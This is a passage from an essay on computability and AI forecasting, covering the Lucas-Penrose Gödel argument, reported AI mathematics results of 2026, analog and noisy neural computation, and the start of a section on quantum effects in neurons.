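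In 1931 Gödel showed that any consistent formal system F containing basic arithmetic leaves some true statement of arithmetic unproved. He gave every formula and proof a number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. This let him construct a statement G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, since checking a proof is simple arithmetic. That would contradict G, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, which means that G is true.

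This shows only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that too. If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which no consistent F can do. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

G is also equivalent to the claim that a program searching through F's proofs for a contradiction never halts. Penrose uses the term "P-sentence" for any claim that a particular computation never halts.

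### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasoned roughly as follows.

1. A machine has a finite number of parts, so it has a definite set of built-in assumptions and kinds of operation. Someone could write these down as axioms and rules. The arithmetic that the machine can assert is then what some formal system proves.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a Gödel sentence that it cannot assert.
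3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this sentence is true.
4. The machine is therefore not a complete model of that person's mind, and the same goes for any other machine.

Adding the missing sentence to the machine as an axiom produces a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. So does adding a rule that generates Gödel sentences forever. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent has to name a definite machine, and he then finds a sentence that it cannot prove.

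He admits that the question on which the machine fails is rather trivial, and that machines may outdo people in nearly every other respect. He also thinks people could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and denies only that a single machine could simulate all of it.

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He applied it to the methods of proof that mathematicians share, whereas Lucas had considered one person at a time. *Shadows of the Mind* concludes that mathematicians do not establish truths by using an algorithm they could know to be sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) accepts this conclusion but does not think it threatens AI, because people could still be using a sound algorithm without being able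 to tell that it was sound.

*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), a survey of the debate, found that most philosophers and logicians do not think the argument is fully convincing, though they disagree about where it goes wrong.

### Can people know that they are consistent?

Gödel's reasoning shows that the machine's Gödel sentence is true if the machine is consistent. To conclude that the sentence is true, a person must therefore know that the machine is consistent. If the machine is supposed to copy the person's own reasoning, the person must know that this reasoning is consistent. But if people are consistent machines, Gödel's second theorem implies that they cannot prove this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* reports that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas before the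 1961 paper appeared. Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines, to which the theorem does not apply.

Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them. An inconsistent system would prove every statement, and people are not willing to assert every statement. He added that people have to assume they are consistent to think at all. But this does not make the assumption true, and an unnoticed contradiction need not lead anyone to assert nonsense. For example, mathematicians relied on the everyday idea of a set without believing every statement, even though the idea turned out to be inconsistent, as Lucas himself mentions.

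In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued that people might never understand a machine as complicated as a brain well enough to find its Gödel sentence. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help. They probably could, since constructing the sentence is mechanical once someone has specified the program. Knowing that the program is consistent is much harder. Chalmers points out that the program might be a simulation of a whole brain that takes in a statement and eventually outputs yes or no. An equivalent set of axioms and rules would exist, but the rules could be as complicated as the brain, and nobody could tell by inspecting them whether they were sound.

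In a reply to nine reviews of *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose (1996) argued that it is enough to know the procedure that produced the program, without understanding the program itself. He imagines engineers who develop robot mathematicians by training and simulated evolution. The engineers may be unable to understand the robots' programs, but Penrose argues that they could use their knowledge of how they made them to construct a formal system covering everything the robots would firmly assert. The robots could construct the same system, and would then find a truth that the system cannot prove.

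This still requires the robots to know that their firm assertions are always true. Knowing how a program was produced does not establish that. A developer can know a neural network's training procedure and every parameter in it without knowing whether it will ever assert a false theorem.

Penrose also thinks it far-fetched that natural selection could have produced an algorithm capable of advanced mathematics, because such mathematics was no use to our remote ancestors. He suggests that selection favoured a general, non-computable ability to understand. But selection could also have favoured a general *computable* ability to reason, since either ability would have met our ancestors' needs.

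### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* contains another argument, which does not require anyone to inspect a program. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method of proof a mathematician could in principle accept. The mathematician, on this supposition, reasons as follows:

- "I trust my methods, so if I am F, then F is sound."
- "F′, which is F plus the statement 'I am F', is then sound too, so its Gödel sentence is true."
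- "F′ cannot prove that sentence. But I have just reached it using only my own methods and the assumption that I am F, which is all that F′ contains."

This is a contradiction, so the mathematician concludes that they are not F, or any other formal system.

Chalmers considers this a much better argument than Lucas's, but thinks the contradiction comes from the mathematician's trust in their own methods, not from the assumption that the mathematician is a formal system. He derives a contradiction without that second assumption. Consider a reasoner who is certain of never believing a contradiction, and a sentence S equivalent to "I do not believe S". The reasoner can work out that believing S would lead them to believe a contradiction. Since they are certain that they believe no contradictions, they conclude that they do not believe S. This conclusion is equivalent to S, so they now believe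 S, and therefore a contradiction. The derivation needs some basic arithmetic and a few ordinary assumptions about how the reasoner thinks about their own beliefs. It would also work for a mind that was not computable, so Chalmers rejects the claim that people can be certain of their own soundness.

Penrose replied that the contradiction disappears if the reasoner makes judgements only about P-sentences. He imagined a reasoner that asserts every true P-sentence and no false ones. This reasoner can safely trust itself because it is not computable, and Chalmers's sentence S is not a P-sentence for it. The contradiction remains for a computable reasoner, because S is then a P-sentence.

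This is a good answer to the objection that self-trust is always contradictory, but it doesn't show that human mathematicians have the kind of knowledge the argument needs. Penrose's imaginary reasoner is right by definition, whereas mathematicians may be a little more confident in their methods than they should be. If so, their reasoning could be computable. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) adds that the logician Peter Koellner and others see logical problems in Penrose's argument that probably can't be resolved, even if mathematicians are sound.

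In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that people can never solve. Lucas believed that Gödel favoured the first possibility, but Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, agrees with Gödel that the theorems alone do not imply it.

### Real and idealised mathematicians

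The argument also concerns what mathematicians could do in principle, given unlimited time and no uncorrected mistakes. Real mathematicians sometimes miss errors, and the computer scientist Drew McDermott used an example of this against Penrose. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and eleven years passed before anyone showed that the proof was wrong.

Penrose accepts that individual mathematicians, and even the whole profession, fall short of the ideal, but he replies that their errors are correctable and that science would collapse if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound. He also asks how people could strive towards a non-computable ideal if their own thinking were computational.

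Computers can get closer to solving an uncomputable problem by correcting their errors. For example, a computer can run many programs and guess "never halts" for each one until that program halts. Every guess will eventually be right, although no Turing machine can decide in general which guesses are already final. A community of computable mathematicians could improve in a similar way without having a method guaranteed to be free of error.

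Another objection is that a person says and writes only a finite amount in a lifetime, so some program could reproduce all of it. The philosopher Tim Maudlin made this point in his review of Penrose's book. Penrose answered that a program with a stored reply to every possible question would be far too large, like Aaronson's table of conversations, and that whoever wrote the replies would need real understanding to get them right.

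Penrose is right about the size of such a table. Gödel's theorem shows that no single program can settle every arithmetical question, but it sets no minimum size for a program, so it does not show that a program for a mathematician's working life would be impractically large.

Gödel distinguished whether a machine can solve a problem from how quickly it can do so. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson describes, he considered whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. A computer can always answer this by trying every string of that length, but there are about 2<sup>n</sup> of them, and for 1,000 symbols the search would take longer than the stars will last. If a machine could do it in a number of steps proportional to *n* or n<sup>2</sup>, Gödel wrote, it could replace mathematicians' mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing axioms. Whether any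 method is that fast in general is essentially the P versus NP problem. That problem concerns how long a computation takes, and it arises even if everything mathematicians do is computable.

### Proving a Gödel sentence from outside

A machine can prove another system's Gödel sentence as a person does, by constructing the sentence, assuming that the system is consistent, and concluding that the sentence is true. In *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, a message to a logic mailing list, an AI researcher recalls inventing a program that argued with Penrose. The program offered to prove Gödel's theorem for any suitable system, and to use any version of arithmetic Penrose liked if he vouched for its consistency.

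Lucas would reply that this second machine has a Gödel sentence of its own, which a person can see is true. That is correct if the person is outside the machine and knows it is consistent, but a person has no outside position when the machine is a model of them. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley illustrated this in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Other people can see that it is true, but Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself. Penrose dismisses such sentences as a travesty of his argument, which is about methods common to all mathematicians. The comparison still works against Lucas's version, which is about individuals.

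People sometimes settle a question by adopting a new axiom, which can look like an ability that no fixed set of rules could have. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) argues that choosing axioms is informal and fallible, and that there seems to be no reason a machine could not do it too. Lucas had considered machines that adopt unproved statements provisionally and drop them if they cause trouble. He answered that if the machine chooses by definite rules, Gödel's theorem applies to those rules as well. He is right, but the resulting limit on the machine may also apply to people.

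### What would follow for forecasts

If the argument worked, the computability claim would be false, and no brain FLOP/s figure would be enough for the affected tasks. Lucas's version affects very few tasks. It implies that a machine could not match people's ability to recognise arithmetical truths when there is no limit on the number or length of those truths. It implies nothing about driving, answering customers' calls or writing software. An emulation of a mathematician would have to differ from the original somewhere, but it might still do the mathematician's job. Carlsmith's tasks all have time limits, so a program exists for each of them and only its size is in doubt.

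Penrose's view that understanding in general is not computable would be a much more serious problem for forecasts of human-level AI. He expects that sensitive enough questioning would eventually expose a computer that lacked understanding, and he wrote that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could keep up the fluent, intelligent conversation he had invented for a robot mathematician. If he is right, no amount of digital computing would be enough for much intellectual work, and the forecasts would fail. Unlike the argument about Gödel sentences, this prediction can be tested by observing what programs do.

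### Mathematics by AI in 2026

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerned how many pairs of points in a finite set in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July, the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. According to that conjecture, any polynomial map that meets a simple condition has a polynomial inverse. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* notes that the example is very quick to check but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

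On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The 1859 hypothesis limits how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from a standard estimate. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

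These programs run on digital hardware, so a computable process can do research mathematics of a very high standard. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a P-sentence, since one can write a program that searches for a violation and halts only if it finds one. The programs' mathematical work is strong evidence against Penrose's broader view that a computer's lack of some non-computable ingredient would become apparent.

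The machines' share of the work varies. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A defender of Penrose could credit Alpöge with the understanding. Crediting a human is harder for the 377 results that OpenAI released in October. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a report that most of them came from a single prompt, whereas the Riemann proof took months of expert guidance.

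The same defender might say that the models' understanding is borrowed from the human writing in their training data. That writing did not contain the answers to open problems, but it may have contained the methods. This would matter for Cotra's evolution anchor, which assumes that a search could produce intelligence without any human examples, but not much for forecasts of what trained models can do, because the writing already exists and the trained model is an ordinary program.

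None of these results refutes the argument about Gödel sentences, because Lucas never denied that a machine could prove a given theorem. If a statement has a proof in a formal system, a program that lists the system's proofs will eventually reach it, so a machine could always have found the Riemann proof in principle. It was surprising that a machine could help find it with practical resources. That supports the task claim directly, but it supports the computability claim only by removing a reason to doubt it.

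If Lean is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence too. Two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof come with a proof that they cannot accept a false proof, but the Lean and Mathlib communities state that this guarantee is relative to set theory. If set theory is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. Mathematicians who rely on the guarantee assume that consistency without proof, and a program can make the same assumption.

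## Analog and continuous signals in neurons

A membrane voltage varies continuously, whereas a digital computer rounds it to a finite number of digits. Some critics of brain-based forecasts think this rounding loses something essential. They may mean that continuous quantities let a brain compute things no Turing machine can, which would make the physical Church–Turing thesis false. They may instead mean that continuous quantities let a brain compute the same things in far fewer steps, which would refute the extended thesis if the advantage were exponential. Or they may mean that continuous quantities let a brain use less energy, which is compatible with both theses but affects how much a digital replacement for a brain costs to run.

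### An infinite table in one number

Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, gave the best-known argument that continuous quantities could compute the uncomputable. Their network has a fixed number of simple processors. At each step, every processor takes a weighted sum of the processors' current values and the outside inputs:

x_i(t+1) = σ(Σ_j a_ij x_j(t) + Σ_j b_ij u_j(t) + c_i).

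Here *x* stands for the processors' values, *u* for the inputs (each 0 or 1), and *a*, *b* and *c* for fixed weights. The function σ changes negative sums to 0 and sums above 1 to 1, and leaves other sums unchanged.

If the network's weights are all rational numbers, it can compute exactly what a Turing machine can, at about the same speed. If the weights can be any real numbers, then for any set of yes-or-no questions, including the halting problem, some network can answer every question correctly, although it may need exponential time.

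The extra power comes from storing an infinite table in a single number. For example, the *n*th binary digit of a number could be 1 if the *n*th computer program eventually halts and 0 if it never does. No Turing machine can compute this number, but a network that had it as a weight could find any answer by shifting the digits along one at a time. Siegelmann and Sontag's construction is more general. For each length of input, they take a circuit of logic gates that gives the right answers. They write the descriptions of all these circuits one after another as the base-9 digits of a single number and use that number as a weight. Every other weight can be a fraction. A network of about 1,000 processors counts along the digits to the circuit for its input length and runs it. The digits are all even, which leaves gaps between the possible values, so the network never has to distinguish between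 two numbers that are almost equal.

The network only looks up answers that were in the weight from the start. An irrational weight such as the square root of 2 would not help, because a Turing machine can compute as many of its digits as needed. Zenil and Hernandez-Quiroz (2007), in *On the Possible Computational Power of the Human Mind*, credit this point to the logician Martin Davis. The weight has to be uncomputable and contain useful answers. A synapse whose strength was set at random would almost certainly have uncomputable digits, but they would not encode the answers to any question. A brain would need some process of growth or learning to put the right digits in.

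In 2011, Jérémie Cabessa and Hava Siegelmann described networks that get the same power from fractional weights that change over time. Broersma and colleagues point out that the network receives these changes from outside, as a series of ever more precise numbers, rather than computing them or learning them from its surroundings. The uncomputable information enters with those numbers.

Siegelmann (2003), in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing*, presents such networks as a natural model of the brain, which encodes data in variables such as membrane potentials and firing rates. But describing a quantity with real numbers does not give it infinitely many meaningful digits. Broersma and colleagues mention ecologists' equations that treat population size as a real number, even though animals come in whole numbers. Similarly, a membrane voltage comes from a finite number of ions.

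### How many digits a computation uses

Siegelmann and Sontag also proved that a network that answers within *T* steps gives the same answer if its weights and values are cut off after a number of bits proportional to *T*.

The proof follows the growth of rounding errors. Suppose that each step multiplies the existing error by at most *c*. After *T* steps, an initial error of δ has grown to at most about δ × c^T. The answer is safe if the final error is less than a quarter, so the number of bits needed is roughly

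T × log₂ c,

plus a few more. A processor that adds up 10,000 inputs with weights no larger than 1 could multiply errors by up to 10,000, which takes about 13 bits per step. A thousand steps would then need about 13,000 bits. This is far more than ordinary computer arithmetic provides, but it is a worst case in which every error pushes in the same direction.

A task with a time limit therefore uses a finite number of digits, and some Turing machine can do it. Siegelmann and Sontag accept this for physical systems too. The long-run behaviour of a weight on a spring depends on the spring's exact stiffness, but over any finite period, replacing that value with a fraction close to it gives the same qualitative behaviour. The tasks that Carlsmith considers take hours or weeks, so some Turing machine could do them even if the brain had an uncomputable synapse.

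This guarantees only that a suitable program exists, as with Aaronson's table of conversations. If a brain contained thousands of useful digits from an uncomputable number, programmers might be able to find them only by measuring the brain. So it matters whether neurons could store and use such digits.

### What noise does to the extra digits

Reading a physical quantity more precisely takes longer. Edwin Beggs and co-authors analysed a range of idealised measuring experiments, and Broersma and colleagues report that in every one the time grew exponentially with the number of bits. To locate a point on a line to one more bit, for example, an experimenter must distinguish regions half as wide. If the first bit took a millisecond and each further bit took twice as long as the last, the tenth would take half a second and the fortieth about 17 years.

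Based on this work, Beggs, Costa and colleagues propose a limit on what any mixture of analog and digital parts can compute in polynomial time. Under their proposal, the analog part can add only random choices and a short hint, whose length grows with the logarithm of the input's length. For a million-bit input, the hint would be on the order of 20 bits. Siegelmann's networks in effect receive a hint whose length can grow as fast as any polynomial of the input's length.

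Noise inside the network is a more serious problem than slow measurement. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen studied networks whose state shifts slightly at random after every step. They required the network to give the right answer with a probability that exceeds one half by a fixed margin. They proved that such a network can do no more than a finite automaton, which is a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape, even if the weights are arbitrary real numbers and the running time is unlimited. The result holds for arbitrarily weak noise, provided that the noise spreads each state smoothly over a range of nearby ones.

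Roughly speaking, noise blurs nearby states together. If the values stay within a limited range, the network can reliably distinguish only a finite number of possibilities, and the next step erases any finer detail. A finite automaton cannot check whether a string of any length contains as many 0s as 1s, because the running count can exceed its number of states. Maass and Sontag found that under Gaussian noise, which occasionally causes large shifts, an analog network cannot even recognise all the strings that begin with 0. If the string is long enough, noise will probably have erased the information about how it began.

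The theorem also covers spiking neurons. Maass and Orponen divide time into short windows, perhaps 30 milliseconds long, and treat the exact times of the spikes in each window as continuous quantities. The result therefore still applies if the timing of spikes, rather than their number, carries the extra digits.

Siegelmann and Sontag acknowledged that their work might be irrelevant to cognition because people often regard neurons as low-precision devices. They also suggested that limited precision might apply only to observers and to a system's interactions with its environment, since their networks' inputs and outputs are all 0s and 1s. This is a fair reply to the objection that no instrument could read the weight. It does not answer Maass and Orponen, because noise in a neuron changes the voltage itself, and the next step starts from the changed value whether or not anybody measures it.

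Real digital computers also have finite memories, so they are finite automata too. The theorem therefore removes the reason for thinking that a noisy analog brain can compute more than a digital computer can. It does not show that an equivalent digital machine would be small or fast.

### Whether analog machines are exponentially faster

An analog machine limited to computable functions could still compute them much faster than a digital one. In *The Complexity of Analog Computation*, Vergis, Steiglitz and Dickinson (1986) conjectured that analog devices cannot efficiently solve problems that seem to take digital computers exponential time. Efficiency here takes into account everything the device uses, including time, size, mass, energy, and the largest forces and accelerations in it. Broersma and colleagues apply this version of the extended thesis to the brain.

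An analog device that looks fast may need too much of another resource. Vergis and colleagues designed a machine of gears and cams for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions. The angles of the shafts represent the variables, and the operator tries to turn one shaft that moves only if the conditions can all be met together. With infinitely accurate parts, the machine could solve 3-SAT arbitrarily fast. Vergis and colleagues conclude that a real machine would need resources that grow faster than any polynomial, assuming that their own thesis holds and that P is not equal to NP.

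They did prove the thesis for one class of smooth systems. Suppose that a device's state *y* follows the equation

dy/dt = f(y, t),

and that the rates of change in two different states never differ by more than λ times the distance between the states. A program can follow the device by taking many small steps and calculating the rate of change afresh at each one. For a fixed period of time, the work needed is at most polynomial in *R*/ε, where ε is the error allowed and *R* is the largest acceleration of any part of the state. The program does not need many digits either. On their calculation, a simulation with a million steps has to round to about 40 bits.

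Limits on acceleration also exclude the uncomputable waves that Pour-El and Richards discovered. Vergis and colleagues note that such waves cannot arise if their second derivatives are continuous. But the proof does not cover quantum systems or systems that behave randomly. Neurons are noisy, so the proof applies to them only with the noise removed, and the program must then add noise back with a random-number generator.

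Bournez, Graça and Pouly (2016), in *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations*, proved a broader result about Claude Shannon's 1941 model of an analog computer. The model connects units that add, multiply and integrate, and it can produce the solutions of any equations of the form

y′ = p(y),

where *p* consists of polynomials. This covers a good deal of biophysics. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations contain exponentials and ratios, for instance, but extra variables with polynomial equations of their own can generate those.

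The difficulty was to find a sensible measure of how long an analog computation takes. Take any system y′ = f(y) and change it to

y′ = f(y) × z, z′ = z.

If *z* starts at 1, it grows as e^t, and the new system follows the same path exponentially faster. By time 10 it has got as far as the original does by time 22,000. A similar trick fits infinite time into a finite period, as in an accelerating Turing machine. So if computing time is measured by the clock, analog machines could solve any solvable problem almost instantly.

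Bournez and colleagues instead measure the length of the curve the whole system traces. By this measure the trick gains nothing, because *z*'s climb to 22,000 counts toward the length. They proved that the problems an analog machine can solve with a curve of polynomial length are exactly those a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. In a neuron, *z* would have to be something physical, such as a voltage or a concentration. Membrane voltages stay within a range of roughly a tenth of a volt, which is too narrow for the exponential growth the trick requires.

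### The digits and operations a noisy signal needs

These theorems allow any polynomial overhead, which could still be too large, so it helps to estimate how precise neurons are. Synapses are a good place to start because many accounts of memory depend on their strengths.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used electron microscopy to reconstruct part of a rat's hippocampus and looked for places where one axon made two or more synapses on the same dendrite. Such synapses have had the same activity on both sides, so the difference in their sizes shows how imprecisely the brain sets them. The figure usually quoted from this work is about 4.7 bits per synapse, or 26 distinguishable strengths.

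This estimate is indirect because the microscope shows only the size of a spine, the small bump on a dendrite where a synapse sits. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* (2023) reports that a spine's size is highly correlated with the current its synapse produces, but *Bayesian reconstruction of memories stored in neural networks from their connectivity* notes that the correlation is not perfect. The brain's imprecision is also at most as large as the observed differences, so the real precision could be better than 4.7 bits.

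A digital simulation could represent synaptic strengths even if this estimate were far too low. An 8-bit number can take 256 values, about ten times the estimated 26 strengths. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 bits of precision, enough for about 17 million values. If synapses had a thousand times as many distinguishable strengths as estimated, each would need about 15 bits, well within those 24.

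Signals that change over time also need enough samples per second. A signal with no frequencies above *B* takes 2*B* samples per second to capture, and the number of bits per sample is roughly

log₂(range ÷ noise).

If a membrane voltage has a range of 100 millivolts, noise of 0.1 millivolts and no important frequencies above 1,000 hertz, the program needs about 10 bits per sample and 2,000 samples per second. Rounding to steps the size of the noise raises the total noise by about 4%. With two more bits per sample, the increase drops to about 0.3%.

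If updating the voltage takes ten FLOP per sample, each neuron needs 20,000 FLOP/s, and 1e11 neurons need 2e15 FLOP/s, not counting handling incoming spikes. Steps of 0.1 milliseconds, which Sandberg and Bostrom recommend to match the speed of ion channels, would raise this to 1e16 FLOP/s. The table shows how the precision would change if neurons were much less noisy than this.

| Noise in a 100-millivolt range | Distinguishable levels | Bits per sample | Standard number format that is precise enough |
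|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 millivolts | 1e3 | 10 | 16-bit |
| 0.1 microvolts | 1e6 | 20 | 32-bit |
| 0.1 nanovolts | 1e9 | 30 | 64-bit |

Making the signal a million times more precise triples the number of bits and leaves the number of operations unchanged, although each operation needs more complex hardware. The number of operations is proportional to the number of signals. If each of 1e15 synapses needed its own continuously updated voltage, the same calculation would give 2e19 FLOP/s. The amount of computation needed to simulate a neuron therefore depends much more on how many separate quantities matter in it, including those in its dendrites, than on whether they are continuous.

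### Chaos and the path a brain takes

The error bound that Vergis and colleagues derived contains the factor e^(λt), where *t* is the length of time simulated. They held *t* fixed, but for a brain that runs for hours the factor becomes enormous. For a membrane voltage that returns to rest with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, λ is 100 per second. After one second the factor is about 3 × 10^43, and the program would have to shorten its steps by that factor to guarantee the result.

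In practice this isn't necessary for a voltage like that. Two copies of the membrane that start at different voltages both drift back to rest, so the difference between them shrinks. The bound must allow for the worst case, in which differences grow at the full rate λ. Chaotic systems resemble this case because small differences in them grow exponentially. Since even three connected neurons can be chaotic, a critic could reasonably argue that no simulation will stay close to a real brain for long.

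Suppose small differences in a brain's state grow exponentially at a rate of 100 per second. The rounding error in a 64-bit floating-point number, about one part in 1e16, would then become as large as the signal in 0.37 seconds. After that, the simulated neurons would fire at different times from the real ones. More precision would not help much, because each extra second of accurate simulation would require another 144 bits of precision.

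But the brain would not repeat its own path either. If its noise is one part in a thousand, two runs of the same brain from the same starting point would diverge within 0.07 seconds, five times sooner than a noiseless brain and its simulation would diverge from rounding alone. The program therefore has no single correct path to follow, so Sandberg and Bostrom's looser standard is enough, as long as each kind of behaviour is about as likely in the simulation as in the brain. Weather models meet a similar standard. They cannot predict whether it will rain on a given day next year, but they can produce realistic weather for that time of year.

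A simulation has to get the probabilities right, because systematic errors don't cancel out the way noise does. If every excitatory synapse were 5% too strong, the network might settle into something like a seizure. Modellers have to avoid such errors by measuring neurons and synapses more accurately, since extra digits in the arithmetic would only reproduce the wrong strengths more precisely.

Chaos could also amplify very small events, so that the opening of one ion channel eventually changes a decision. The brain would then be unpredictable, but it would be harder to replace with a program only if the small events carried information that improved its decisions. If they are random with respect to the task, a program can use its own random numbers and perform equally well on average.

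### Why analog circuits can use less energy

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, quotes power consumption figures of about 17 watts for a brain and 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster, more than 100,000 times as much.

Part of the explanation may be that analog devices do more with each component. Chirimuuta gives the example of signalling with a forearm. Someone who only holds it up or down sends one bit at a time, but someone who varies its angle can send several, limited by how well the other person can judge angles. Similarly, an analog circuit can add two currents by joining two wires, whereas a digital adder needs many transistors. According to Chirimuuta, a 1998 comparison by Rahul Sarpeshkar, the engineer whose synapse model Carlsmith used, showed that analog computing can in principle use far less energy and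 far fewer components, while digital computing achieves a much better signal-to-noise ratio.

Whether analog or digital circuits use less energy therefore depends on the precision required. An analog circuit can halve random noise by averaging four times as many measurements, so each extra bit of precision takes about four times as much work, and ten extra bits take about a million times as much. A digital adder needs only one more small group of transistors for each extra bit. At a precision of a few bits, which may be all that a synapse has, analog circuits can use much less energy. Most modern computing needs more precision, and Chirimuuta accepts that the extra energy used by digital circuits has been worthwhile.

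The energy advantage affects the price of running AI, but it doesn't suggest that a brain does anything a digital computer cannot do, or that it takes exponentially fewer steps. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, 2 megawatts costs $200 an hour, which is more than most workers earn but not an impossible sum. A forecaster who considers only the price of chips could therefore give too early a date for AI that is cheaper than people. If electricity became the main obstacle, engineers could build analog chips. Some already make *neuromorphic* hardware, which copies selected features of nervous systems to save energy.

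### The argument that brain function depends on living tissue

Chirimuuta goes further and concludes from the brain's efficiency that human-like general intelligence is not feasible on digital hardware. Chirimuuta deliberately sets aside what is computable in principle, so the points above about Turing machines do not refute this argument.

Chirimuuta's argument rests on a distinction between two kinds of system. A system is *practically medium independent* if some formal description accounts for all its known capacities and people could feasibly implement that description in a fundamentally different material. A laptop qualifies because its behaviour depends on patterns of 0s and 1s that other components could also carry. Any other system is practically medium dependent, and Chirimuuta expects brains to be of this kind.

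1. Nervous systems evolved under tight limits on energy and materials.
2. The cheapest way to process information is to exploit whatever physical properties the available material has. In living cells these include the shapes of proteins and chemical reactions that the cells already used for other purposes.
3. A medium-independent system leaves most of those properties unused. It even spends energy on stopping them from interfering, as a computer does when it runs a fan.
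4. Evolution could not afford that waste, so the brain's abilities probably depend on many fine details of its chemistry.
5. A description that included all those details would be too expensive to run on a digital computer.

The first four steps are plausible, and they are a reason not to assume that only spikes matter. Spikes trigger the release of chemicals, and Chirimuuta cites the philosopher Rosa Cao's point that every neuron has a set of chemical sensors. Chirimuuta also cites Milinkovic and Aru (2026), who make a related argument about how digital and biological computation differ.

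The fifth step is much less secure, because a process can be useful to a cell and still take little computation to imitate. A chemical that spreads slowly through tissue might add up the activity of thousands of synapses while using very few of the brain's resources. A program might do the same with a few additions ten times a second. Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about how much detail a model can leave out, and mentions a 2018 study in which an extremely simplified model of visual cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

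Chirimuuta also says that nobody has yet established how much computation the chemistry would take, and suggests estimating it. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates give a rough idea. They put a model with metabolites and neurotransmitters at 1e25 FLOP/s, more than five million times the speed of El Capitan. That is far beyond any present budget, but physics does not rule it out. A model of every molecule would take 1e43 FLOP/s, which is out of reach on any realistic assumption. The argument therefore depends on which level of detail the brain's abilities require, and the need for efficiency does not establish which one.

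Chirimuuta's conclusion also concerns only human-like general intelligence, by which Chirimuuta means a system that has all human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, and gets them by approximating the brain's own algorithms. Many forecasts of human-level AI concern only performance on tasks. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, treat consciousness and intelligence as separable in principle, so a theory that ties consciousness to living cells need not limit what a program can do. Chirimuuta allows that artificial networks may already have an "alien form of information processing" that people may want to call intelligence. If so, the brain's dependence on its chemistry would count against whole-brain emulation and against estimates that assume a computationally simple model of each neuron, but it would not settle whether AI can match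 humans on tasks.

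## Evidence for quantum effects in neural signalling

The theorems about analog computing do not cover quantum systems. A critic can therefore accept that noise limits what a membrane voltage can compute and still argue that neurons use quantum physics in a way that no digital computer could simulate with a feasible amount of computation.

Every molecule in the brain obeys quantum mechanics, but so do the parts of a computer chip, and obeying quantum mechanics does not by itself make a system hard to simulate. In their review of the evidence, *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum*, Gassab, Adams and colleagues (2026) therefore ask whether a particular quantum effect is needed to explain what a living system does, or whether a classical model explains it just as well.

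A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states. Quantum computing needs the superposition to be coherent, meaning that its parts keep their phase relations. The different possibilities can then reinforce or cancel one another, and a quantum computer uses this to make wrong answers cancel. Contact with the surroundings destroys the phase relations, which is called decoherence. The system then behaves as if it were in one of the states, chosen at random, and a program can imitate that with a random-number generator. Quantum computers also rely on entanglement, a link between separate particles that produces correlations no shared history could explain.

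A quantum process in the brain would change a forecast of human-level AI only if it met four conditions:

- *Duration*: coherence lasts long enough to affect the process in question.
- *Influence*: the quantum process changes spikes or synapses.
- *Usefulness*: the change makes the brain better at tasks.
- *No substitute*: no cheap classical method gives the same help.

A critic has to establish all four points. For example, quantum events that triggered spikes at random would influence signalling but probably wouldn't be useful. Quantum effects are a bigger problem for whole-brain emulation, because an emulation might have to reproduce a quantum process that shaped behaviour without improving it.

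### How long a firing neuron could stay in superposition

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long a neuron could remain in a superposition of firing and resting. When an axon fires, sodium ions rush in through the bare patches of its membrane. Their number is

N = π d L f × ε₀ ΔU / (q h),

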